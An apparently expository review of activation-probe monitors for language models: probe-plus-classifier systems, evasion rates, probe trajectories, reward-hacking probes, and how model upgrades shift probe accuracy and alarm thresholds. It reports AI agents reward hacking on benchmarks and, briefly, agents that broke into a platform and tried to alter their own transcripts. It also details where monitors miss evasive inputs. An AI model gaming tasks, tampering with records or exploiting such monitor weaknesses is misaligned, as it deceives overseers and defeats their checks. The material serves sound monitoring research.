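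The Gemini probes are still weak against deliberate evasion. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as parts of a story, the rolling-attention probe missed 42% of them, while Flash missed 21%.

In Anthropic's system, a high probe score triggers a second check by a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines both:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives an exchange +2 and the classifier gives it −3, the final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the classifier's score can outweigh a moderately positive score from the probe. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other. This may explain why adding a probe helped more than adding a second classifier. Karne's combination of seven monitors did worse than the best one alone, so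 the benefit depends on the monitors and how one combines them.

In December 2025, Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%, which is about 55,000 second checks and 500 final alarms per million exchanges. If 100 of the million were bad, at most a fifth of the final alarms could be real, but 500 alarms are far more manageable than 10,089.

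The system used about a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier that checked every exchange. It flagged at least as much traffic as that classifier, which flagged 0.038%. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts to break the new system, compared with two in 226,000 for the single classifier. Those counts are too small to show which is safer, but they are not evidence that the new system is weaker.

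### When written reasoning is not enough

Developers often monitor AI agents with another language model, which reads the agent's actions and written reasoning. This works less well if the important reasoning never appears in the text. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published several documents on this problem on December 2, 2026. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can use an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. It warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that in AISI's tests of models before release, many of the properties that make monitoring possible are already weakening, some faster than expected.

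Anthropic gives a similar reason for its growing interest in reading activations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that its interpretability team has moved away from the long-term goal of fully understanding neural networks and towards work that can improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If written reasoning becomes less informative, activations are the obvious alternative, but their usefulness depends on having a probe for the right property.

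#### Reading the course of a score

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk et al., 2026) tested whether activations reveal that a reasoning model is about to give a harmful answer. In 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, the written reasoning didn't match the final answer, as when the reasoning looked safe but the answer was harmful. The researchers ran a probe at every token of the prompt and the reasoning, and used the series of scores, which they call a probe trajectory, to predict the answer.

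The probe turns each activation into a shorter vector and keeps the highest value so far for each entry in that vector. If the first token gives (0.2, 0.9) and the second gives (0.7, 0.1), the stored vector after two tokens is (0.7, 0.9). A linear classifier then scores the stored vector. Its weights can be negative, so the score can fall as well as rise. With weights of −1 and 1, the score in this example falls from 0.7 to 0.2.

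Across seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, keeping the highest values gave an average AUROC of 0.925 for predicting a harmful answer, and averaging over tokens gave 0.913. Reading only the last token gave 0.720, and its score changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. In an earlier abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Chrabąszcz and colleagues reported that averaging performed close to random, but the full results show little difference between averaging and keeping the highest values.

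The researchers also had three language models read the written reasoning and predict whether the answer would be harmful. For each of the seven models, a probe that kept the highest values beat all three, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.97 compared with 0.66 to 0.88. The probe had an advantage because it was trained on labelled examples. Training it on existing texts, with a question asking the model whether they were harmful, worked nearly as well as training it on each model's own reasoning.

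How the score changes during reasoning can add information beyond its final value. Suppose the score reaches 0.9 on two prompts, then falls to 0.1 during the reasoning on one but stays at 0.8 on the other. The two prompts have the same highest score but different last scores. Chrabąszcz and colleagues computed many such features, including trends, peaks and the size of fluctuations, and trained a second classifier on them. The most informative features described where the score settled for harmful answers, and how erratically it moved for wrong answers in mathematics.

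The second classifier helped most where the original probe was weak. In 34 of 112 combinations of model, training data and test data, the probe's AUROC was below 0.70, and the second classifier raised it by 0.217 on average. Where the probe scored above 0.90, the gain was usually 0.01 or 0.02. Part of the gain on weak probes may be achievable by just reversing their scores. On one dataset, the probe for Gemma 4 12B had an AUROC of 0.307, so it tended to rank harmful cases below harmless ones, and reversing its scores would give 0.693. The second classifier did more than reverse the ranking, since it reached 0.802 when trained on other data and 0.933 when trained on data like the test set.

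The evidence is weakest for the cases that motivated the study, where the written reasoning and the answer didn't match. In these cases, both the simple probe and the second classifier caught only about 40% of the harmful answers at a 5% false-positive rate. The second classifier did better in six of eight comparisons, but there were so few cases that the difference could be due to chance.

Anyone running a live monitor also has to choose how long to wait before relying on its prediction. Predictions of harmful answers improved gradually as the model reasoned, so relying on an early one would lose accuracy. Predictions of mathematical errors were nearly as good after 5% of the reasoning as at the end. Such an early signal may partly reflect the difficulty of the question, like some of the correctness signals described earlier.

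#### Catching reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high score on a task without doing what the task was meant to require, for example by finding the answer key or exploiting a faulty test. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for this behaviour in AI agents. Goodfire sells tools for inspecting and monitoring models, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

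The researchers used a difference of means on simple synthetic code examples to find a direction associated with reward hacking. They then searched ordinary internet text for passages that scored high along that direction. One passage described computer makers who design processors to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. Another described an image-processing system that hid information it would need later in an almost invisible signal. These passages suggest that the direction captures something broader than a pattern in the training code. They also suggest that an agent might trigger a false alarm merely by reading or writing about cheating.

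Goodfire tested three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts. These rates depend on a fairly broad definition of reward hacking, which includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying solutions from memory after being told to solve the problem independently.

According to Goodfire, the probes catch cases that language models miss when reading the agents' written reasoning, and they work well on data unlike their training data. That makes them a useful addition to a text monitor. To replace one, they would also have to catch the cases it finds, at a similar false-positive rate. Agents can also tamper with the text that a monitor reads. Goodfire points out that OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to alter their own transcripts. This evidence doesn't establish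 whether a high probe score shows that an agent meant to cheat.

False alarms are a much smaller problem when the behaviour is this common. If half of 1,000 attempts involve reward hacking, a monitor with 90% detection and a 1% false-positive rate raises 450 true alarms and five false ones. During training, a developer could use these alarms to pause individual runs. Many alarms on the same task could also reveal that its tests are broken or that it is impossible to complete honestly, allowing the developer to fix the task before training continues.

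## What an upgrade does to a probe trained earlier

Companies often compress their models to make them cheaper to run, fine-tune them on new data, or replace them with new releases. Any of these upgrades can make an old probe unreliable, because the probe's weights fit the old model's activations. The upgraded model may still represent a request's harmfulness, but along a different direction from the one the probe reads, a change called representational drift. An upgrade can also weaken the signal itself, in which case a new probe would do poorly too.

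### How a signal moves away from a probe

Suppose each of a model's activations had only two numbers. Activations for wrong answers centre on (−1, 0) and those for right answers on (1, 0), and both groups have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The best linear probe has weights (1, 0), so it uses only the first number. The centres are two standard deviations apart, which gives the probe an AUROC of 0.92.

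Fine-tuning then rotates both groups by 60°, which moves the centres to (−0.5, −0.87) and (0.5, 0.87). They are still two standard deviations apart, and a new probe with weights (0.5, 0.87) would again reach an AUROC of 0.92. But the frozen probe still uses only the first number, where the centres now differ by one standard deviation, so its AUROC falls to 0.76. After a rotation of 90°, its AUROC would be 0.5, which is chance level.

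Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, derives the general rule for round groups of equal size. If the centres are d standard deviations apart and rotate by an angle θ, the frozen probe keeps a share cos θ of the separation:

AUROC = Φ(d·cos θ / √2)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A rotation of 30° would cost the probe in the example only 0.03, leaving it at 0.89.

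Real activations have thousands of numbers and don't form round groups, so the angle is only a rough guide. Tsatsos trained harm probes on four base models (models that have only learned to predict text) with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then ran each probe without retraining on two successors of its base model: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model fine-tuned on text from DeepSeek-R1. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. In the reasoning models, the frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation available to a new probe, more than the 82% to 86% predicted by the rule. Part of the rotation was probably at right angles to the probe's weights, so it didn't change the probe's output.

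Drift can also involve more than rotation. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fitted to a model that was still in training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. Undoing the rotation recovered about half of the lost performance, and recovering the rest also required stretching or skewing the activations.

Comparing a frozen probe with a retrained one shows how much of the lost accuracy comes from drift and how much from a weaker signal. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) makes this comparison for a model going through reinforcement learning, using probes that read which item in a list belonged to a given name. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a retrained probe reached 0.792. About half of the loss therefore came from drift, and the other half remained after retraining.

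### Twelve routine updates

The broadest test of frozen probes is Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, which covers two small chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. Duan trained linear probes for four properties:

- **Harmfulness:** whether a request is harmful.
- **High stakes:** whether a prompt describes a high-stakes situation, using synthetic prompts built from templates.
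- **Personal data:** whether a text contains personal information.
- **Refusal:** whether a request is unsafe or only sounds unsafe, as in "How can I kill a Python process?"

The probes read the last token of the prompt, after the chat template, at six layers. For each layer, Duan trained five probes on different subsets of the data.

Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision. The other seven used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves a layer's weight matrix W unchanged and learns a small correction to add to it, the product of two thin matrices A and B:

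new weights = W + AB

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At the rank of 16 that Duan used, A and B together contain about 131,000, less than 1% of the number in W. Three of the updates used LoRA and were aimed at general instructions, safety and privacy. Three more merged the same corrections permanently into the weights. The last, QLoRA, applied safety training to a quantized model.

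Three forms of quantization were available only for Qwen, so there were 21 updated models. With four properties, six layers and five probes each, that makes 2,520 test cells. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop, and an AUROC below 0.70 as a failure. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.75 before the update.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Failures |
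|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Across all forms of quantization, 1.9% of cells had a large drop. Duan's explanation is that quantization is designed to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning is not. Merging the LoRA correction made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the weight change itself, not from how the operator applies it.

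Duan calls QLoRA the most damaging update, but the QLoRA figures come only from safety training, while the LoRA figures average over three kinds of training. Safety training particularly damaged the harmfulness probes, so QLoRA's higher rate may partly reflect the training data.

#### Which probes suffered most

| Probe | Median AUROC before | Median change | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
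| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |

These rates understate the effect of fine-tuning, because a third of the cells involve quantization, and those cells had only 16 large drops in total. The personal-data probes must therefore have had large drops in at least 82% of their fine-tuning cells. The refusal probes had large drops in at most 12% of theirs.

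Part of the contrast comes from the AUROC scale. By the formula above, a probe that starts at 0.993 must lose about 35% of its separation before its AUROC falls by 0.05, while one that starts at 0.848 must lose only about 19%. The probes with the lowest starting scores also had the most large drops.

Duan suggests that personal data is a narrow, surface-level property and that fine-tuning easily displaces its signal. Some of the training also dealt directly with personal data, but that can't be the whole explanation, because in a smaller set of tests the personal-data probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 under all three updates, including updates aimed at safety.

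#### Drift or loss?

Duan retrained probes on the updated models in 42 cells and recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost performance. For example, at that rate a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85 would return to about 0.948. So in most of these cells, the signal was still present but had moved. Duan also restored old probes without new labels by mapping the updated activations back to the old ones.

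In another 12 cells, probes that read the model's response lost 0.082, compared with 0.030 for probes that read the prompt. The sample is small, but it suggests that upgrades may be a particular problem for self-evaluation probes, many of which read the model's answer.

#### Predicting the failures

Rechecking every probe after every update takes work, so Duan tried to predict which probes would get worse. The predictors used only information available before testing the updated model, such as the type of update, the layer, the probe's original performance, and how far apart the two classes were in the old activations. Duan scored the predictions by the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relationship, and compared them with lookup tables of average changes in similar cells.

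| Left out of the training data | Best lookup table | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| One monitored property | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Duan had required a gain of at least 0.05, and the predictor achieved it in every test except the one that left out a model, which is a concern for anyone hoping to apply it to a different model. The result for new families is also less impressive than it looks, because LoRA and merged LoRA counted as separate families. When the test left one out, the training data still included nearly identical results from the other.

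The predictor could still help decide what to check first. When there was time to recheck only 30% of the cells, it found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the simpler methods did. Duan recommends it only for this, not as a substitute for testing.

#### How far the results reach

The 2,520 cells are far from independent. Six of the 14 fine-tuned models are merged copies of others, which leaves eight separate fine-tuning runs. However, Duan repeated the safety training with three random seeds and got similar results. Both original models are very small by current standards, and none of the updates was a new release.

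The synthetic high-stakes data matters less to the main conclusion. Without it, the rate of large drops rises to 47.6% for LoRA and 58.9% for QLoRA, but stays at only 2.5% for quantization. The four properties don't include whether the model's own answer is right, which is a bigger limitation for monitoring internal checks. Duan's results are mainly about harmful content and other properties of the prompt.

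### Why some harm probes last longer

Duan's harmfulness probes had large drops in over a third of cells, but Tsatsos's barely changed, and the study of 138 fine-tuned models described earlier found almost perfect scores at the request's last token. Differences in the data are one likely reason. Tsatsos trained and tested on XSTest, the collection of safe and unsafe requests that Duan used for the refusal probe, the most stable of the four probes. In the study of 138 models, the two classes were so far apart that the probe could lose much of its separation without a visible change in AUROC.

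Another possible reason is that the probes read different tokens. Duan's probes read the end of the chat template, while Tsatsos used no template and averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions, which had been trained further to act as assistants. Probes trained on the base models to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text transferred well to the post-trained versions at the text itself, but less well where the model forms its answer. Swapping activations between versions supported this, since from the middle layers on, activations after the text carried the change in the model's judgments and those of the text did not. If the same is true of harm, a probe that reads the request should transfer better across an upgrade than one that reads the template.

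The direction that controls refusal changes much more when a base model becomes a chat model. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing the model's own refusal direction from its activations cut this to 1%, but removing the base model's only cut it to 95%. This is consistent with the stability of Duan's refusal probes, which learned whether a request was unsafe, not whether the model refused it. Duan also started with chat models that had already learned to refuse.

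### Truth and self-evaluation

Probes trained on a base model to detect whether written statements are true also seem to work on the chat version of that model. Du and colleagues trained probes on five sets of true and false statements and tested them on a sixth. On the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the base model's probe was between 2.3 percentage points less accurate and 3.8 points more accurate than the chat model's own probe. Results for Mistral 7B were similar. The base model's truth direction also switched the chat model's verdict between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as effectively as the chat model's own direction did.

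However, an upgrade can change a model's behaviour while barely changing a probe's readings. Laubrock found that truth was almost perfectly readable in every base and post-trained model, even for statements with negations. Yet several base models judged these statements poorly until post-training fixed their answers. A truth probe would have given almost the same readings before and after post-training.

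These studies used statements that the model had not written. A self-evaluation probe must predict whether the model's own answer is right, so the correct labels can change when the model is upgraded. If a model gets the capital of Australia wrong before an upgrade and right afterward, the probe's score for its answer should rise from low to high.

#### Correctness probes during pre-training

Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, tracked correctness probes through pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. They used published checkpoints (intermediate versions) of OLMo 3 7B, an open model. The probe predicted from the text of a problem alone whether the model would solve it in at least half of its attempts. The problems covered mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning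 and programming.

A probe trained on OLMo at step 200,000 had an average AUROC of 0.764 at that checkpoint and 0.751 at the last one. A probe trained at step 1,400,000 scored only slightly higher at the last checkpoint, 0.778. On another open model, Apertus 8B, the AUROC of the earliest probe fell from 0.781 to 0.743. These probes were small transformers that read every layer. A linear version averaged only 0.58 on OLMo at step 800,000, so the results don't show that a linear probe would last as long.

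Liu and colleagues conclude that the link between activations and correctness is an invariant property of the architecture. A simpler explanation is that the probe learned to recognise hard questions, most of which stay hard throughout training. Their baselines, a linear probe and the model's loss on the prompt, don't rule this out.

One of their own tests supports this. They damaged the model from step 800,000 by adding random noise to its weights, which cut its average score from 0.50 to 0.29. The probe could still rank the questions, with an AUROC of 0.76, but its average prediction fell only from 0.52 to 0.46, so it missed most of the model's decline.

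#### Evaluation awareness across post-training

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone may be testing it. It is a useful comparison because *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) measured it at several stages of training, though it doesn't concern harmful content or the correctness of an answer. The paper looked for the direction of evaluation awareness in four versions of OLMo 3: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning on example replies, the model after preference training, and the final reasoning model. The direction was a difference of means over 16 pairs of prompts, which told the model that it was talking to either a real user or an AI evaluator.

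The directions in the three post-trained versions were nearly identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998 (angles below 4°). Their cosine similarity to the base model's direction was 0.72 (about 44°) in the 7B model and 0.83 (about 34°) in the 32B model. The direction therefore changed mostly during supervised fine-tuning, when the signal also became easier to read.

A probe trained on the fine-tuned model should be much safer to use on later versions than one trained on the base model. But Heidari and colleagues computed a new direction at each stage rather than testing a frozen probe. Tsatsos's results also show that even a 35° rotation need not do much harm.

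#### The missing test

No one appears to have published a test of a frozen self-evaluation probe across released upgrades, such as from a base model to its chat version or from one chat model to the next. Liu and colleagues also tested probes during post-training, but only between checkpoints of the same instruction or reasoning run.

Other studies keep the model fixed and change the questions or the token the probe reads. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a correctness probe for Llama kept 81% of its advantage over a simple baseline on new datasets, while those for Gemma and Qwen did worse than the baseline on average. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) moved probes to a different token. The best probe for Gemma 2 2B fell from an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.70, and no probe for Qwen 2.5 3B did significantly better than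 chance. If self-evaluation probes can fail after such small changes, it would be unwise to assume that they survive an upgrade.

### When the signal becomes easier or harder to read

Retraining a probe helps only if the upgraded model still has a readable signal. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, compared 20 base models on six tasks, including judging the truth of statements and detecting harmful requests. They defined probe error as 1 − AUROC and found that, with plenty of labels, it fell steadily as models got larger:

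E(N) = A·N^(−α)

N is the number of parameters in billions. For the truth task on Qwen2.5 models, A was 0.15 and α was 0.22, so doubling the model's size reduced the error by about 14%. Across the five model families, each doubling reduced the error on this task by between 7% and 24%.

A second formula adds the number of labels, D:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

The error is 0.5 with no labels and approaches E(N) as the number of labels grows. For the same task and models, B was 3,400. With 1,000 labels, the formula gives an error of about 0.32 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.18 for a 72-billion-parameter model. With 100,000 labels, the smaller model's error would fall to about 0.10. Formulas fitted to the smaller models in a family predicted the error for the next larger one to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

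A company moving to a larger model in the same family can therefore expect a retrained probe to work better and need fewer labels. But Wu and Wei did not follow any model through training, so their laws don't predict the effect of an upgrade that leaves the size unchanged. For harmful content, such an upgrade may make a retrained probe slightly better. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), new probes separated harmful from harmless requests better in safety-trained models than in their base models, by 0.026 to 0.043 AUROC.

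#### A confidence signal that training erased

Signals related to self-evaluation may be less dependable. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) studies whether activations reveal a poor next-token prediction when the model's output looks confident. It measures the correlation between a probe's score and the model's error on each token, after controlling for the probability of the most likely token and the overall size of the activation. In 14 models, these controls removed an average of 60% of the correlation, so most of what the probes measured was ordinary output confidence.

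Carmichael then followed two Pythia models through training, both open and trained on the same text. At the earliest checkpoint, the correlation was 0.315 in the 1B model and 0.297 in the 1.4B model. By the end, it had fallen only to 0.246 in the 1B model but to 0.106 in the 1.4B model, even though the larger model had become better at predicting text. Carmichael retrained the probe at every checkpoint, so drift can't explain the loss. More flexible probes didn't recover the signal in the final model either.

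The same thing may happen between released models. The correlation was 0.286 in Llama 3.2 1B but only 0.091 in the 3B version, although Wu and Wei's laws would suggest a higher correlation in the larger model. The correlation stayed between 0.21 and 0.28 in Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the Qwen chat models that Carmichael tested also kept the signal.

Carmichael attributes the loss in Pythia to the combination of 24 layers and 16 attention heads, because all three models with that design lost the signal and the six others kept it. Three models are weak evidence for such a specific cause, and no other Pythia model had either 24 layers or 16 heads, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The result also concerns next-token predictions on ordinary text, not answers to questions. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.093 on Carmichael's measure, yet the trivia probe described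 earlier predicted that model's correct answers with an AUROC of 0.80. So a probe can be useful on a model that scores poorly on this measure, but perhaps only by using information already in the output probabilities.

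## How alarm rates change when probe rankings do not

An upgrade can break a monitor without making its probe worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If all the scores rise together, their order and the AUROC stay the same, but more harmless requests score above the old threshold. Testing AUROC alone will miss this failure.

### A worked example

Suppose a probe's scores for harmless requests follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The operator sets the threshold at 2.326, which 1% of these scores exceed. The scores for harmful requests also follow a normal distribution, with mean 2.5 and the same standard deviation, so the AUROC is 0.96 and the monitor catches 57% of harmful requests.

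An upgrade then turns every score s into 0.5 + 1.1s. The harmless scores now have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.1, so the threshold is only (2.326 − 0.5)/1.1 = 1.66 standard deviations above their mean. About 4.8% of harmless requests exceed it. For a service handling a million harmless requests, false alarms rise from 10,000 to about 48,000. Detection of harmful requests also rises, to 80%, but the AUROC is still exactly 0.96 because the upgrade preserves the order of the scores.

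If every score instead fell by 0.5, the monitor would flag only 0.24% of harmless requests, but detection would drop from 57% to 37%. An operator who noticed only the drop in false alarms might mistake the shift for an improvement.

Linear probes are prone to shifts that move every score by the same amount. If an upgrade adds the same vector d to every activation, the score changes from w·h + b to w·h + b + w·d. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) tested this effect on constructed scores. A pure shift left the AUROC unchanged but lowered accuracy at a fixed threshold from 73.5% to 55.0%. Weakening the signal relative to the noise changed the AUROC by up to 0.13.

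AUROC can also understate a loss of ranking accuracy at the strict thresholds operators use. In the study of twelve routine updates, Duan's high-stakes probes lost a median of only 0.014 AUROC, but the share of cases they caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable threshold, even when the model stays the same. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested monitors on an AI agent that had just read a tool result containing a planted instruction. The monitors predicted whether the agent would carry out the instruction in each of ten attempts at the same task. One had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to give false alarms in 5% of tasks, it caught none of the 38 tasks with an unsafe attempt. Two other monitors, with thresholds meant to give false alarms in 10% of tasks, gave them in 18.7% and 20.0%.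 False alarms add up over repeated attempts, as they do over the tokens of a long prompt, which makes it hard to keep the overall rate at its target.

### Frozen thresholds on public models

The most direct evidence on upgrades comes from Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained a linear probe on one public model to detect harmful prompts, set its threshold to flag 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts, and froze the probe and threshold. They then ran the same test prompts through the model's successor and counted how many scored above the old threshold. The models had at most 9 billion parameters.

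Phase 1 covered seven upgrades. Six went from a base model to its chat version, and one went from the Llama 3 8B base model to Llama 3.1 8B. Two of the seven were also tested on a second dataset, for a total of nine comparisons. Phase 2 covered nine more upgrades, mostly from one chat model to the next or from one stage of post-training to the next.

Shire and Kim divided the false-positive rate after each upgrade by the rate before it. If the rate at least doubles, the monitor "fails closed", meaning that it flags many harmless prompts it used to pass. If the rate falls to half or less, it "fails open" and lets more through than the operator intended. These are ten of the 18 comparisons:

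| Upgrade | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts caught | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Phase 1** | | | |
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to chat (Aegis 2.0 data) | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | −0.006 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to chat (WildGuardMix data) | 9.5 | 71% → 89% | −0.004 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | +0.001 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.000 |
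| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | +0.004 |
| **Phase 2** | | | |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | +0.003 |
| Llama 3 8B chat to Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2.3 | 77% → 84% | −0.001 |
| OLMo 2 7B, supervised fine-tuning to preference training | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.000 |
| Qwen2 7B chat to Qwen2.5 7B chat | 1.03 | 74% → 70% | −0.004 |
| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | −0.004 |

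In Phase 1, the monitor failed closed in eight of the nine comparisons. In Phase 2, it failed closed in two and open in one, and its false-positive rate changed by less than a factor of two in the other six. The largest rise was in the table's first row, where the false-positive rate went from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio in the table is higher than 15 because it averages the ratios from many random divisions of the prompts. No AUROC changed by more than 0.0058. None of the 18 comparisons would have met Duan's criteria for a large drop or a failure.

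Detection rose in all ten comparisons that failed closed, as in the worked example, so the harm to the operator was the extra false alarms. An operator who could tolerate them might even prefer the new operating point. The last row shows a more dangerous failure. When Mistral's chat model went from v0.1 to v0.2, the false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its old value and detection fell from 0.738 to 0.365, while AUROC only went from 0.978 to 0.973. This is the only such case among the 18, so it is little evidence of how often upgrades make monitors fail open.

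The failures aren't limited to linear probes. Shire and Kim also tested a small neural network as the probe, and it failed closed in seven of the nine Phase 1 comparisons, compared with eight for the linear probe. Comparing the two models' activations would not have given a reliable warning. The two Llama base models scored at least 0.993 at every layer tested on a standard similarity measure where 1 means identical, yet false positives tripled.

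#### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

The increase can be much larger among harmless prompts with alarming words, such as the XSTest question about killing a Python process. At layer 16, the frozen probe flagged 5.3% of XSTest's safe prompts on the Mistral base model and 48.0% on the chat version. Upgrading from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini raised the false-positive rate by 17% on the main test prompts but more than doubled it on XSTest.

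Tsatsos found a similar rise on OR-Bench, another collection of harmless prompts that sound alarming. At their default threshold, an estimated harm probability of one half, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of these prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models trained from them. The AUROC for separating these prompts from toxic ones changed by −0.015 to +0.042. A company whose users often ask about security or medicine could therefore see far more false alarms than it would expect from a test on everyday requests.

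#### How much of the change could be chance

Measuring a rate as low as 1% takes many examples. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, deals with security detectors whose scores shift whenever their developers retrain them, and gives a rule for planning such measurements:

n ≈ 4 / (r²p)

Here p is the false-positive rate, r is the acceptable relative error at 95% confidence, and n is the number of harmless examples needed. Measuring a 1% rate to within half its value takes 1,600 examples, and measuring it to within a quarter of its value takes 6,400.

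Shire and Kim set each Phase 1 threshold on only 1,000 harmless prompts, so it depended on roughly the ten highest scores. By Berlin's rule, the rate could easily be off by 60%. To keep a single split from deciding the result, Shire and Kim split the harmless prompts at random 1,000 times and averaged the results. Each time, they also compared the two models on the same prompts with the same threshold, which removes some of the noise.

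The smaller changes are still uncertain. The original model also missed the 1% target, through sampling error alone, so Shire and Kim tested whether the upgraded model missed it by more. Of the seven Phase 1 upgrades on the main dataset, only those of Mistral and Gemma 2 clearly did. With thresholds set for 5% false positives, where sampling error is smaller, six of the seven clearly missed the target by more than the original. But at 5%, five of the ten comparisons that had failed closed no longer counted as failing closed, because their rates rose by 56% to 83% instead of doubling. An operator should therefore measure the change at the target rate in use.

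### Why the two phases cannot be pooled

It would be tempting to add the phases together and conclude that 11 in 18 upgrades break a monitor's threshold, or to compare them and conclude that upgrades of base models are more dangerous than upgrades of chat models. The design supports neither conclusion, because the phases differ in several ways at once:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of upgrades | No surviving written rule | A rule fixed before any test scores existed |
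| Starting model | Always a base model | A chat or partly post-trained model, with one exception |
| Input | Raw text | Chat template, except for the one base model |
| Tokens averaged | The whole prompt | The user's message only, in templated prompts |
| Prompts | Two datasets | One dataset |
| Harmless prompts used to set the threshold | 1,000 | 5,000 |

Feeding raw text to a chat model is unusual, and this alone might move the scores. The exception in Phase 2 doesn't settle the matter, because the step with the largest rise, from OLMo 2's base model to its fine-tuned version, was also the step at which the input changed from raw text to a chat template. The later steps changed little. Shire and Kim mention an anonymous submission on OLMo 3 and Apertus models which found that upgrades of post-trained models moved a frozen threshold less than upgrades of base models. That makes the same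 pattern here more plausible but doesn't show how much of it comes from the input format.

Changing the token that a probe reads can even reverse the direction of the failure. Shire and Kim repeated Phase 2 with probes that read the last token of the templated prompt. With these probes, the upgrade from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 chat halved the false-positive rate instead of doubling it, and the upgrade from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 cut the rate to about a quarter instead of barely changing it. No upgrade failed closed. The probes also used different layers in some cases, so the token may not be the only cause, but a result for one probe does not reliably predict the result for another probe on the same model.

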